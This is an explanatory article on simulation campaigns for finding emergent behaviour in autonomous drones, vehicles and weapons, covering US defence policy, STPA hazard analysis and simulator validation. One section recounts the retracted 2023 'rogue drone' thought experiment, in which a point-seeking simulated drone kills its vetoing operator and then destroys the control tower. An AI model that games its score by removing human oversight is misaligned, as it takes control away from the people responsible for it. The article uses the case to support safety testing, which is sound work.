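# Simulation campaigns for finding emergent behaviour in autonomous systems before they are fielded

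## What a simulation campaign looks for

A simulation campaign is a set of many simulated runs designed together to answer questions about a system. Engineers run campaigns on driving software, drones and software agents before putting them into service, and the largest reach billions of runs. Part of the work is routine, such as checking whether a car stops in time or a drone holds its height in wind. The harder part is finding behaviour that nobody anticipated when writing the software or the test plan.

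Autonomous systems choose their own actions in changing conditions without continuous human control. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, in which people delegate a task to a machine, from artificial intelligence (AI), which is one means of carrying out that task. An autonomous system can run on hand-written rules, on components that learned from data, or on both. Testers can measure a learned component separately, for instance by counting how often a camera's software names the right object. But they have to judge the whole system by what it does on a mission, with its hardware and the people around it.

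Developmental testing looks for faults and checks the design while engineers are still building the system. In operational testing, typical users try the real system in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for service. Simulation campaigns are most useful during development, when faults are still cheap to fix. Operational testers also use simulation for situations too rare or dangerous to stage, but US law does not let them base their conclusions on simulation alone.

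A campaign that looks for unplanned outcomes has two targets. One is emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which arises from interactions among components, systems or surroundings. Suppose a hospital buys delivery robots that each follow a sensible rule to stop when another robot is near and let it pass. When two of them meet in a corridor, both stop, and neither moves until a nurse pushes one aside. Nobody programmed this standoff, and testing one robot alone would never produce it.

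The other target is the improper association, where a learned component links a cue to an answer because the two went together in its training data, but the link does not hold in use. Suppose engineers train a drone's camera software to recognise military trucks, and nearly all their truck photographs come from bases with gravel yards. The software may learn to detect gravel instead of trucks. If so, it will score very well on more photographs from the same bases, but it will miss a truck parked on asphalt and report trucks in an empty quarry.

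### Why emergent behaviour calls for simulation

Definitions of "emergent" differ in ways that matter to testers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines emergent behaviour as "unexpected patterns, actions, or behaviors" that come from simple components interacting inside a complex AI system, and that nobody explicitly programmed. Under this definition, whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends partly on what the observer expected. Read strictly, the definition also excludes the corridor standoff, which arises between two systems and not within one, so testers need a wider definition that includes interactions between systems.

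The philosopher Mark Bedau's 1997 paper *Weak Emergence* defines emergence in a way that does not depend on anyone's surprise. In the definition, a rule D fixes how the parts of a system S change from one moment to the next, and P is some large-scale feature of S. P is weakly emergent if one can derive it from D and the external conditions (whatever reaches the system from outside), but only by simulating the system's history step by step. The emergence is "weak" because P follows entirely from the parts and what happens to them.

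A formula gives a falling stone's height after three seconds, with no need to work out the first two seconds. Bedau illustrates the opposite case with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rules fit into a couple of sentences, but that number isn't apparent from them, and people found it by running the pattern.

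Testers can find weakly emergent behaviour only by running the whole system. Reading the code more carefully or perfecting each part in isolation will not reveal it. Each run derives the behaviour only for the external conditions it was given. If the wind changes, or one radio message arrives a tenth of a second later, the behaviour strictly speaking has to be derived again. A campaign therefore needs many runs, and its conclusions about the conditions between those runs are inferences from a sample. The simulator also has to include the interaction in question. For example, a simulator with perfect radio will never show two drones jamming each other's radios, even if they do so in the field.

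Bedau's "only" needs some qualification. Engineers can sometimes prove a fact about every possible run without running the system, for example that a railway signalling system never gives two trains the same stretch of track, and the Department of Defense's guidebook includes such formal verification among its methods. It is also hard to show, for any particular behaviour, that there is no shortcut around simulation. But nobody has a general shortcut for a machine that uses learned vision, has a physical body and shares the road with others, so engineers have to either simulate it or try the real machine.

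### Why tests written from requirements miss both targets

Most test plans start from requirements, such as a rule that the vehicle shall stop within a certain distance of a pedestrian. A tester sets up a pedestrian or a dummy, runs the vehicle, measures the distance and records a pass or a fail. This method is sound and worth keeping, but it tests only the requirements that somebody thought to write down, under the conditions listed in the plan.

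Tests based on requirements can miss emergent behaviour in two ways. If no requirement mentions standoffs between robots in corridors, no test will set one up. Odd behaviour may also occur during a test of something else without affecting the score. For example, a car can pass a test of stopping for a pedestrian even if it then creeps backwards. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are also often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Broad prohibitions help to some extent. A rule that no robot may block a corridor for more than a minute would catch a standoff whatever its cause, but only if a test brings two robots together.

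An improper association is hard to catch because the system still passes its tests. The requirement concerns trucks, but the software answers correctly on the test photographs because of the gravel. In hand-coded software, a tester could trace the requirement to the lines that carry it out, but AI-enabled systems have no such lines. The Department of Defense's manual says they "derive their logic from patterns and features within training data". Keeping some photographs out of training is not enough, because the manual allows the ordinary test dataset to come from the same population as the training data, in which case it will contain the same gravel. Independent testers must therefore also hold a dataset that the developers never see and that contains examples unlike the training data. This dataset can expose an improper association if whoever assembles it happens to vary the right cue.

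Sometimes the missing item is a condition. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the International Date Line, taking down navigation, fuel systems and part of the communications. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recounts the episode and suggests that some of the code could not handle the sudden jump in time. The F-22 has a pilot and is not autonomous, and a careful reader of the code might well have found the fault, so it is probably not emergent in Bedau's sense. Still, simulating the crossing would have taken very little effort, as long as the simulator ran the real flight software. A campaign that mechanically varies position and clock time can find such a case even if no one suspects the date line.

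### What US policy asks for

The testing rules in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, call for realistic developmental and operational testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The department's guidebook reproduces these rules. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, such as the Phalanx anti-missile gun that many navies use. If developers change a system after its first operational test, testers must check that its critical safety features still work and look for new operating states, using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible.

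The Department of Defense's manual also requires testers to characterise emergent behaviour as a system learns and changes with the data it encounters, and to document unexpected or emergent behaviour in the system under test. They must also connect the live system to simulation so that they can explore the operational space thoroughly and reach failure states safely. The manual does not specify how much simulation is needed or at what point emergent behaviour disqualifies a system.

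The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, or generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots and the agents built on them. This is a large gap, because these are arguably the techniques most likely to produce behaviour nobody designed. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for them mature. The directive's testing rules don't exempt either technique, so an autonomous weapon that learned by reinforcement still needs the analysis of emergent behaviour, but its testers don't have the manual's detailed procedure to follow.

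The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive dates from 2012 and had never had a fixed revision cycle. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, published in July, still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline. The memorandum also tells the department to bring related guidance into line, but the manual still carries its original date of December 9, 2024 and no later amendment. Finally, the memorandum orders standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, to be published only "where appropriate".

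The department has disclosed very little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Any findings so far from the required analysis of emergent behaviour are not public.

### The rogue drone story of 2023

The best-known case of strange behaviour in a military simulation was only a thought experiment. On June 1, 2023, the *Guardian* reported an account by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, in which a simulated drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences and a human operator could veto its attacks. The drone killed the operator. When it was told not to do that, it destroyed the control tower that transmitted the vetoes. News outlets around the world repeated the story, and the retraction came a day later. The Air Force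 denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton said he had been describing a thought experiment, and that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Wood argues that if the story had been true, the simulation would have done its job. Nobody would have been hurt, the weapon would have failed the review set out in the directive, and the designers would have learned of a fault they could work on. Simulated testing exists largely to find such faults. Wood worries that public outrage at each discovery would teach developers to hide what they find or to stop looking. A manufacturer afraid of scandal could have dealt with the F-22 fault by quietly keeping the aircraft away from the date line.

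This seems right but incomplete. Some critics replied that even an invented case showed the need for international law to guarantee meaningful human control. Wood objects that the drone in the story was already under human control. But the drone removed that control, so the objection helps the critics more than it hurts them. In the second half of the story, forbidding the drone to kill its operator did not solve the problem, because it could still earn more points by silencing the operator in other ways. Testers would make the same mistake if they patched a strange behaviour and moved on. They have to find the cause, remove it and run the simulation again.

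Hamilton's remark about not needing the experiment is also partly right. Anyone who reads that scoring rule can work out that silencing the operator would raise the drone's score. But someone has to run the simulations to find out whether a particular drone, with its own sensors and training, would ever discover this, and under what conditions.

Surprising behaviour can also be useful. Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College, whom Wood cites, propose placing a robotic system in a situation it is badly equipped for, to see whether it finds new ways of fighting. A campaign will turn up both faults and useful surprises, and someone has to tell them apart.

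### The steps of a campaign

Practice varies, and testers often go back a step or two, but the work runs roughly in this order.

1. Decide what the campaign is for: which version of the system, in which use, and what decision the results will inform.
2. List the conditions. A condition that testers vary between runs, such as wind, is a factor, and each value they give it is a level. All the combinations of factor values that the system may meet form the condition space, which is nearly always far too large to run in full.
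3. Build the simulator and check it. Validation means checking that a simulator represents reality well enough for a stated use. The difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world is the reality gap.
4. Spread a first set of runs over the condition space. Coverage is how much of the space, by a stated measure, the runs have sampled. Without the measure, a coverage figure means little.
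5. Search more closely where the first runs look interesting. To save time, testers can fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical approximation of the simulator, to the completed runs and use it to choose the next ones. They are after failures, and also performance boundaries: places in the condition space where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour.
6. Probe the learned components for improper associations, by changing a cue that ought not to matter (the gravel under the truck) and leaving everything else alone.
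7. Put several systems into the same simulated world, together with the people and machines they will meet, and watch for behaviour that none of them shows alone.
8. Judge what turned up, and explain it. The rule or person that decides whether an observed behaviour is acceptable is the test oracle. For behaviour that nobody specified there may be no rule ready, and then a person has to look.
9. Work out what the runs say about risk, and decide whether to stop or go on.
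10. Take the findings to the real system. Testers re-create the most worrying cases in live trials where they safely can, correct the simulator where it disagreed with the world, and repeat the affected runs whenever the software changes.

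## Listing the conditions the system may meet

A test team starts by breaking the mission into phases, such as take-off, survey, return and landing. For each phase, it works out what the system has to do, where, when and with whom. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends this breakdown, partly because testers of autonomous systems may themselves have to derive the requirements from what the mission needs.

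The answers become factors, which the guidebook sorts into families: weather, terrain, background clutter, adversaries and teammates. Background clutter is anything in the scene that has no part in the mission, such as wildlife or bystanders. Weather alone includes temperature, humidity, cloud, rain, wind and sun angle. Testers also need factors for communications, faults inside the system and the timing of events. Then they choose levels for each factor. Some factors fall into natural categories, but others, like wind, vary continuously, so testers have to pick a few values.

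### An invented example: four drones and one landing pad

Four survey drones work from a single landing pad on a harbour quay. The example is invented. The pad holds one drone at a time, and the drones exchange radio messages to settle which lands next. Each drone breaks off its landing if its software calculates that the crosswind is too strong. An operator on the quay can order a drone to land regardless. A first pass through the families might produce this list:

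| Family | Factor | Four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Wind speed | 0, 5, 10, 15 metres per second |
| Weather | Visibility | clear, rain, fog, darkness |
| Terrain | Pad surface | dry, wet, icy, covered in netting |
| Clutter | Structures near the approach | none, moored ship, parked crane, swinging crane |
| Other actors | Air traffic | none, gulls, helicopter, a stranger's drone |
| Communications | Delay of messages between drones | 0.1, 0.5, 2, 5 seconds |
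| Faults | Fault in one drone | none, weak motor, dirty camera, stuck altimeter |
| Timing | Gap between arrivals | 0, 10, 30, 60 seconds |
| Adversaries | Satellite positioning | normal, weak, jammed, faked |
| System state | Battery charge on return | 40, 30, 20, 10 per cent |

Ten factors at four levels each give 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At 30 seconds a run, one machine would need about 364 days to try each combination once, and 1,000 machines would need less than nine hours, so this list is short enough to run in full. Adding a fifth level to every factor would raise the count to 9,765,625, which would take one machine more than nine years.

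The list looks reasonable, but it gives only one wind value for the whole harbour. The next method shows why this gap matters.

### Tracing dangerous commands to their causes

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that starts with the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to what could cause them.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** A loss occurs when people with a stake in the system lose something they value, such as a life, a drone or a day's survey. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. In the harbour, hazards include a drone in the air without enough charge to land and two drones flying too close together. "Battery failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. Naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

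In step 2, the analysts draw a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what commands what and what information comes back. The operator is at the top, the software of the four drones is below, and the motors are at the bottom, with radio messages passing sideways between the drones. For each controller, human or machine, the analysts write down the model of the world it relies on (its process model) and the rules it uses to choose commands. If the process model is wrong, a controller can give a dangerous command even though every part is working.

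**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** A command can be dangerous in four ways:

- The controller fails to give it.
- The controller gives it when it should not.
- The command comes too early, too late or out of order.
- The command stops too soon or goes on too long.

Leveson and Thomas describe this set as provably complete. The analysts also have to state the circumstances in which a command is dangerous, since engineers would never build in one that was always dangerous. For example, breaking off a landing is usually prudent, but it is dangerous when the battery cannot support another attempt.

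In **step 4**, the analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain how a controller could come to give that command. Bowers and Thomas (2024) work through nearly the same case with the X-47B carrier drone in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*. In their example, the aircraft has no measurement of crosswind at the landing site. Its software infers the crosswind from how much the aircraft slips sideways at altitude, finds it too high and breaks off the landing at once, although fuel is low. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so they expect a landing and see no reason to force one. If they request a landing again, the aircraft breaks off again.

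Nothing in this story has failed. For the harbour, the story provides at least three factors that the table lacks: the difference between the wind at approach height and at the pad, what the operator's screen shows, and how long the operator takes to override the software. It also gives the team a specific combination to run, with strong wind at approach height, calm air at the pad and a low battery. Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing scenarios to lists of single causes, because this hides the interactions between causes. A team should therefore include the whole scenario in the campaign as well as its factors.

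The fourth step also covers correct commands that have no effect. In the handbook's example of an airliner's automatic brakes, a wet runway can cause harm in two ways. Water can keep the wheels from spinning up, so the computer doesn't detect the touchdown and doesn't brake. Alternatively, the computer brakes but the aircraft keeps sliding. A checklist would list "wet runway" only once, so testers might check only for sliding.

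Systems that share a task need some extra analysis because no single controller is in charge. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied an extension of STPA for coordination to Norwegian missions with several drones. They observed degraded communication, unclear roles, and operators and drones working to different intentions. For the harbour, this suggests a scenario in which two drones have each received a message assigning it the pad.

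### How well STPA works

Bowers and Thomas describe the best-documented trial on an autonomous aircraft. In July 2023 the US Air Force first flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks that had learned by reinforcement in simulation. A team carried out STPA after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the analysis found 50 more safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One issue, which a list of weather and terrain would not have led testers to, concerned a limiter that clipped each of the network's commands to a safe range. The limiter did not check combinations of commands or keep track of earlier ones, so the network could have rocked the aircraft in growing swings without breaking any limit.

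*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and other bodies applied STPA to real systems that had already passed standard assessments. The organisers then compared the results with safety events they had not disclosed to the participants. The specialists found real flaws that earlier teams had missed.

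Both results are encouraging, but Thomas co-wrote the handbook and both evaluations, and the second evaluation relies largely on surveys of the participants. Neither evaluation included a control group that spent the same number of days taking a second look by some other method, so the second look itself may explain some of the results.

According to the guidebook, the quality of an STPA analysis also varies with the skill of the analysts, and the method does not produce probabilities. The list of four kinds of unsafe command may be complete, but the list of scenarios that lead to them is not. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for these scenarios so that reviewers can find gaps.

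The conditions that make learned components fail are the hardest to list. Tate and Sparrow (2018) point out in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that it is generally impossible to work out which inputs would make a deep neural network produce a given output. Analysts can write "the camera software fails to recognise the pad", but they cannot trace the failure to fog, netting or the colour of the paint. Bowers and Thomas assumed that their network might do anything at any time and checked whether the safeguards could handle it. This is a sound way to examine safeguards, but it does not identify the conditions that make the network fail.

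### Recorded operations and incident reports

Testers can also draw conditions from recordings, such as flight logs, traffic video or a harbour's weather records. Recordings are good for setting levels because they supply numbers that STPA cannot. A year of wind measurements on the quay would show how strong the wind gets, how quickly it changes and whether it ever blows hard in fog.

But a recording covers only past events involving the systems present at the time, and missions change. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. A tester who relied on records of its early use would have had no reason to list target speed as a factor.

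Incident reports cover rare events better, and they often describe the order in which things went wrong. But they include only problems that somebody noticed and wrote down. Reports from crewed aircraft leave out many problems that pilots corrected without reporting, and an autonomous system would have to handle those problems alone. Incident reports also don't show how often the same conditions caused no harm. Before the F-22s' computers crashed at the date line, no incident report would have led a tester to list longitude and clock time.

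STPA doesn't need records of past operation or accidents, so it is the natural place to start with a new kind of system. It probably helps to do it first, before past accidents narrow the analysts' imagination, and then to use recordings to set the levels of each condition and incident reports to look for missing conditions.

All three methods make the list longer. Twenty factors at four levels each give about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take over 1,000 years to run on 1,000 machines at 30 seconds a run. Section 4.2.12 of the guidebook says an autonomous system may meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. It gives no derivation, but the harbour's conditions reach that range with four drones and a landing pad. Elsewhere the guidebook describes fast simulations that cover trillions of scenarios. To finish 1.1 trillion runs in a year, each of the 1,000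 machines would have to complete about 35 runs a second, which would require a very crude simulator. In practice, teams run a sample of the combinations.

### Limits on where the system may operate

A developer can also shorten the list by restricting where and when the system operates. For road vehicles, the conditions a driving system is designed to operate in are called its operational design domain. They include roads, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, in any weather except snow.

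Suppose the harbour team excludes ice, fog and winds of 15 metres per second from the operational design domain. Three factors lose a level each, and the original table shrinks from 1,048,576 combinations to 442,368. The real reduction is smaller, because testers still need runs that cross the domain's boundary. The wind can rise while all four drones are over the water, and they then have to detect that they have left the domain and land safely. The domain also describes mainly the surroundings, so a team that takes its factors from it alone will tend to miss internal faults, late messages and low batteries.

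ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the main international standard on this problem for road vehicles. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The car may fail to perceive its surroundings correctly, its software may cope badly with small variations in sensor data, or it may make a decision that people nearby do not expect. An older series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Engineers using ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes as specific conditions in a driving scenario that set off a reaction by the system and may lead to a hazardous event. An example would be low sun that blinds a camera.

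The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The unknown hazardous area, often called "unknown unsafe", matters most here. According to ASAM, the aim is to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

A scenario can be unknown for two reasons. Every relevant factor may be on the list, but nobody has run that particular combination. A campaign can find such scenarios, and this is a large part of its value. The scenario may instead depend on a factor missing from the list, in which case it can be found only by improving the list, however many more runs are done over the same factors.

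### How the list goes wrong

Tate and Sparrow compare autonomous systems with car tyres. Tyre testers can use physics to work out which conditions matter, but there is no such theory for autonomy, so a team cannot be sure that its list contains the right factors. An omitted factor stays fixed in the simulator at whatever value a programmer happened to give it. If the simulated harbour has flat, dull water, no run will show sunlight glinting off waves into a landing camera, and the results will look as if glare did not matter. An easy precaution is to list the simulator's fixed settings and vary some of them in a few runs, including those that everyone considers irrelevant.

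Levels can be too coarse. Suppose the drones break off a landing when the crosswind exceeds 12 metres per second, so that at 10 they all land and at 15 they all give up early and fly to a reserve site. In a gusty wind of around 12, each drone might get halfway down, break off and give up its turn to the next, until all four are low on charge. Tests at the table's wind levels would miss this. Where the software has written thresholds, testers can put a level on either side of each one. Learned components have no written thresholds, so testers have to search for the conditions where behaviour changes sharply. The guidebook also warns against making a factor so detailed that it wastes runs.

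Teams also tend to treat factors as independent. Suppose an icy pad, weak batteries and four drones arriving at once each occur on one day in ten. If they were independent, all three would coincide on one day in a thousand. But a sudden cold storm could cause all three, and if they always occurred together, that would happen on one day in ten. A plain grid also wastes computing time on combinations that cannot occur. Recordings help with both problems because they show which conditions occur together.

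The last mistake is to reduce a sequence of events to a fixed setting. In the table, messages between drones arrive two seconds late for the whole run. A real radio link might work perfectly, drop out just after one drone has claimed the pad, and come back ten seconds later, when another drone has claimed it too. Describing a dropout takes at least a starting time and a duration. With 30 possible starting seconds and 10 possible durations, 300 settings replace the four levels of message delay, and the original million combinations grow to 78.6 million, which would take about 75 years to run on one machine. Few teams have the computing time to do this for every factor, so it makes sense to vary the timing mainly in scenarios where STPA has shown that the order of events matters.

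## Building a simulator and checking it against reality

The harbour team assumed in its estimates that one run takes 30 seconds of computing. If four drones need ten minutes to come home and land, the simulator has to run 20 times faster than real time. At real-time speed, the original million combinations would take about 20 years on one machine, or a week on 1,000 machines. A simulator's speed depends largely on how much of the real system the team includes in it.

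### What to simulate and what to keep real

In a live test, real people operate real systems. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, and in a constructive simulation, both the people and the systems are simulated. The harbour team could fly the real drones, seat a real operator at a console that shows simulated drones, or simulate everything, including the operator on the quay.

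Testers can do constructive runs by the million, but the simulated operator does only what a programmer guessed a real one would do. When a drone low on charge keeps breaking off its landing, the outcome depends on how soon the operator overrides the software. In a constructive run that delay is a number somebody typed in, so measuring it takes a virtual run and ten minutes of a real person's time. Testers also mix the types, for instance by flying one real drone over the quay while three simulated ones send it radio messages. The Department of Defense's guidebook advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

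Running a simulation faster than real time can distort the results, because some autonomy software works properly only in real time. Suppose a route planner searches for 50 milliseconds and then takes the best path it has found. If the simulated world runs ten times faster, the planner gets a tenth of the computing for each decision and picks worse paths than it would in flight. If the simulator instead pauses the world until the planner finishes, no decision is ever late, and the team will miss every fault that late decisions cause. To check timing, the guidebook recommends running the software on the type of computer the system will carry, connected to a real-time simulation. The harbour team could still use fast runs to study battery use in wind, and keep real-time runs for disputes over the pad.

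The simulator can contain the actual flight software or a model of it. A model lets the team start before the software exists, but it leaves out the software's bugs, such as the one that appeared when F-22s crossed the International Date Line. The guidebook recommends using the exact software where practical, and warns that the buyer may have to negotiate access to it in the contract.

There are several steps between a model and the finished machine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines four:

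- **Model-in-the-loop:** engineers try out algorithms as abstract models on ordinary computers.
- **Software-in-the-loop:** they run executable code, which can be very close to the final version, still on ordinary computers.
- **Hardware-in-the-loop:** they connect the final hardware of one subsystem, running its final software, to a simulated environment.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** they put a real vehicle on a test bed or track and surround it with a partly virtual world.

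A simulator can model physics and sensors in more or less detail. Treating each drone as a moving point may be enough to study how four drones negotiate over a pad. Simulating a landing in gusts requires modelling forces, motor response and the airflow around the moored ship. Sensors are harder to simulate. A simple simulator skips the camera and gives the drone's software the pad's true position, so its runs can't reveal cases where the camera software mistakes netting for the pad. A detailed simulator generates the images the camera would see, but this takes far more computing, and small errors in the images can change what a learned component recognises.

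Recorded footage avoids rendering errors, but the view in it does not change when the drone turns. Engineers call testing with such footage open-loop testing. A search for emergent behaviour nearly always needs closed-loop testing, in which the surroundings respond to what the system does.

More detail doesn't always make a simulator better. The guidebook suggests deciding which questions and behaviours matter, then starting with simple models and refining them step by step. One way to refine them is to add a detail, repeat a sample of runs and keep the detail only if the answers change.

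### From cheap runs to accurate ones

No simulator is both fast enough to cover the harbour's combinations and accurate enough to establish what the real drones would do. Section 5.1.1 of the Department of Defense's guidebook therefore has the team alternate between fast tests and accurate ones. The team first runs large batches on a fast, simplified simulator, beginning with single components. These batches show roughly where a component always succeeds, where it always fails and where the outcome is in doubt. The team then uses its slow, accurate runs on the doubtful conditions, because more tests of the others would teach it little.

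If the accurate runs match the fast ones, the team adds components or widens the range of conditions and starts again. A mismatch usually means the fast simulator contains a wrong assumption, so the team corrects it and repeats the affected batches. For example, with a steady wind of 10 metres per second, every drone might land in the harbour team's fast simulator. A few hundred slower runs with gusts show some drones abandoning their landings at 9 metres per second. The team adds gusts to the fast simulator, reruns the batch and finds that landings become doubtful at a lower wind speed than it thought.

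This procedure corrects errors only in the conditions the team tests with accurate runs. If the low-fidelity simulator leaves out glare, the team will count low sun among the certain successes and never test it with an accurate run, so the error can persist however many times they repeat the procedure. It seems worth reserving some of the accurate runs, perhaps a tenth, for conditions drawn at random from those the low-fidelity simulator had apparently settled.

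### Validating a simulator with matched runs

The European Commission's regulation separates verification, which establishes whether the simulator does what its design requires, from validation. Game engines, for instance, differ in how they represent rotation, so a team that joins two of them has to verify that a left turn in one is still a left turn in the other. Validation also requires data from the real system.

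The team should begin by writing down what the simulator will be used for and how much error is acceptable. "Predict how often a drone misses the pad, to within two percentage points" is specific enough to check. The team then runs the same software under the same conditions in the simulator and in the real world, several times each. It can't control the wind on a real quay, so it measures the wind during each flight and feeds the measurements into the simulator to avoid mistaking a difference in the weather for a simulator error.

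Testers following the guidebook then compare the spread of the simulated and real results as well as their averages. Suppose the edge of the landing pad is one metre from its centre. Simulated and real drones both touch down on average 0.3 metres downwind of the centre, but the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 0.1 metres in simulation and 0.5 metres in reality. If the errors follow a bell curve, the simulated drones practically never overshoot the downwind edge, while the real ones do so on about one landing in twelve.

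Measuring spread takes a fair number of flights. If five real landings give a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 1.44 metres. If 20 landings give the same standard deviation, it runs from 0.38 to 0.73 metres.

The guidebook also recommends combining real and simulated runs in one statistical analysis. The analysis might show that wind has the same effect in both but that a wet pad matters only in reality, and the team would then know to repair its model of the pad. Adjusting a model until it fits real data is called calibration. A simulator with enough adjustable settings can match almost any 20 landings, so the team needs to validate it on flights that weren't used to calibrate it.

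The last step is accreditation, an official decision that a simulator is acceptable for a stated use. For example, a simulator accredited for predicting missed landings in wind is not automatically accredited for predicting the effects of glare or radio jamming. The Department of Defense's manual requires verification, validation and accreditation for any simulation that supplements live data in an operational evaluation. When the simulation mixes live, virtual and constructive elements, the checks must focus on how accurately it represents the system's performance and its environment.

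Teams most want to simulate events that are too dangerous to stage, so they can't get matched real runs to check those simulations against. The harbour team can measure a nearly empty battery on a bench and fly one drone in gusts, but it will not send four drones with nearly empty batteries to compete for one pad over water. Its confidence in that simulation has to come from tests of the parts and of milder versions of the event, neither of which tests the full interaction.

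### A pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how often simulated failures recurred with a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and connected it to Apollo, an open-source driving program. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian starts, how far the pedestrian walks before stopping, and how long the stop lasts. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so an unsafe run was not necessarily a collision.

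Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2 per cent were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases for the test track: two failures, three safe cases that lay near failures, and two that looked robustly safe. A Lincoln sedan running Apollo then drove them 23 times against a dummy on a motorised platform. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation (metres) | Closest distance in each track run (metres) | Unsafe track runs |
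|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs that repeated simulated failures, five were unsafe (62.5 per cent), and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 that repeated cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe (93.3 per cent). The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests. If its results had no bearing on the track results, the chance that five or more of the six unsafe runs would be among the eight repeated failures would be less than 1 per cent.

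The percentages are very uncertain. With eight runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 62.5 per cent is about 24 to 91 per cent, and repeats of the same two cases provide less information than eight different cases would. The driving software also dates from January 2019, so these figures are not a reliable guide to how a current car would perform.

One of the 15 runs of "safe" cases was unsafe in reality. Safe cases made up 98 per cent of the simulated total, or about 1,268 cases. If one in 15 of these were unsafe, the simulator would have missed about 85 failures, compared with roughly 16 real failures among the 26 it flagged. This is not a fair estimate, because ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for lying near failures. But it shows how a campaign can miss more failures than it finds, even when the rate of missed failures is low. One run of S1, a supposedly robust case,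 also came within 30 centimetres of the limit.

Fremont and colleagues simulated the conditions recorded in four track runs five more times each, to separate the simulator's errors from those of the track equipment. They compared the car's paths with a worst-case measure on which a deviation of one metre or one second counts as 1. The track and the simulator differed by 5 to 11, while repeats of the same simulation differed by 1 to 4. On a measure averaged over the whole path, the difference was about 0.9 to 1.4 between track and simulator and 0.2 to 0.4 between repeats. So the simulated car usually stayed fairly close to the real one but strayed much further at its worst moment, which is often what matters for a collision. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough for simulation alone to guarantee anything about the real car.

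The researchers suspected several causes for the gap between the simulations and the track tests. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator misrepresented a slight uphill slope. Its laser scanner returned fewer points than a real one, and Apollo ran on different hardware. Repeats of one simulation differed even though the simulator was deterministic, so that variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. Some of the gap came from the track tests, where the dummy's platform couldn't start automatically, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended.

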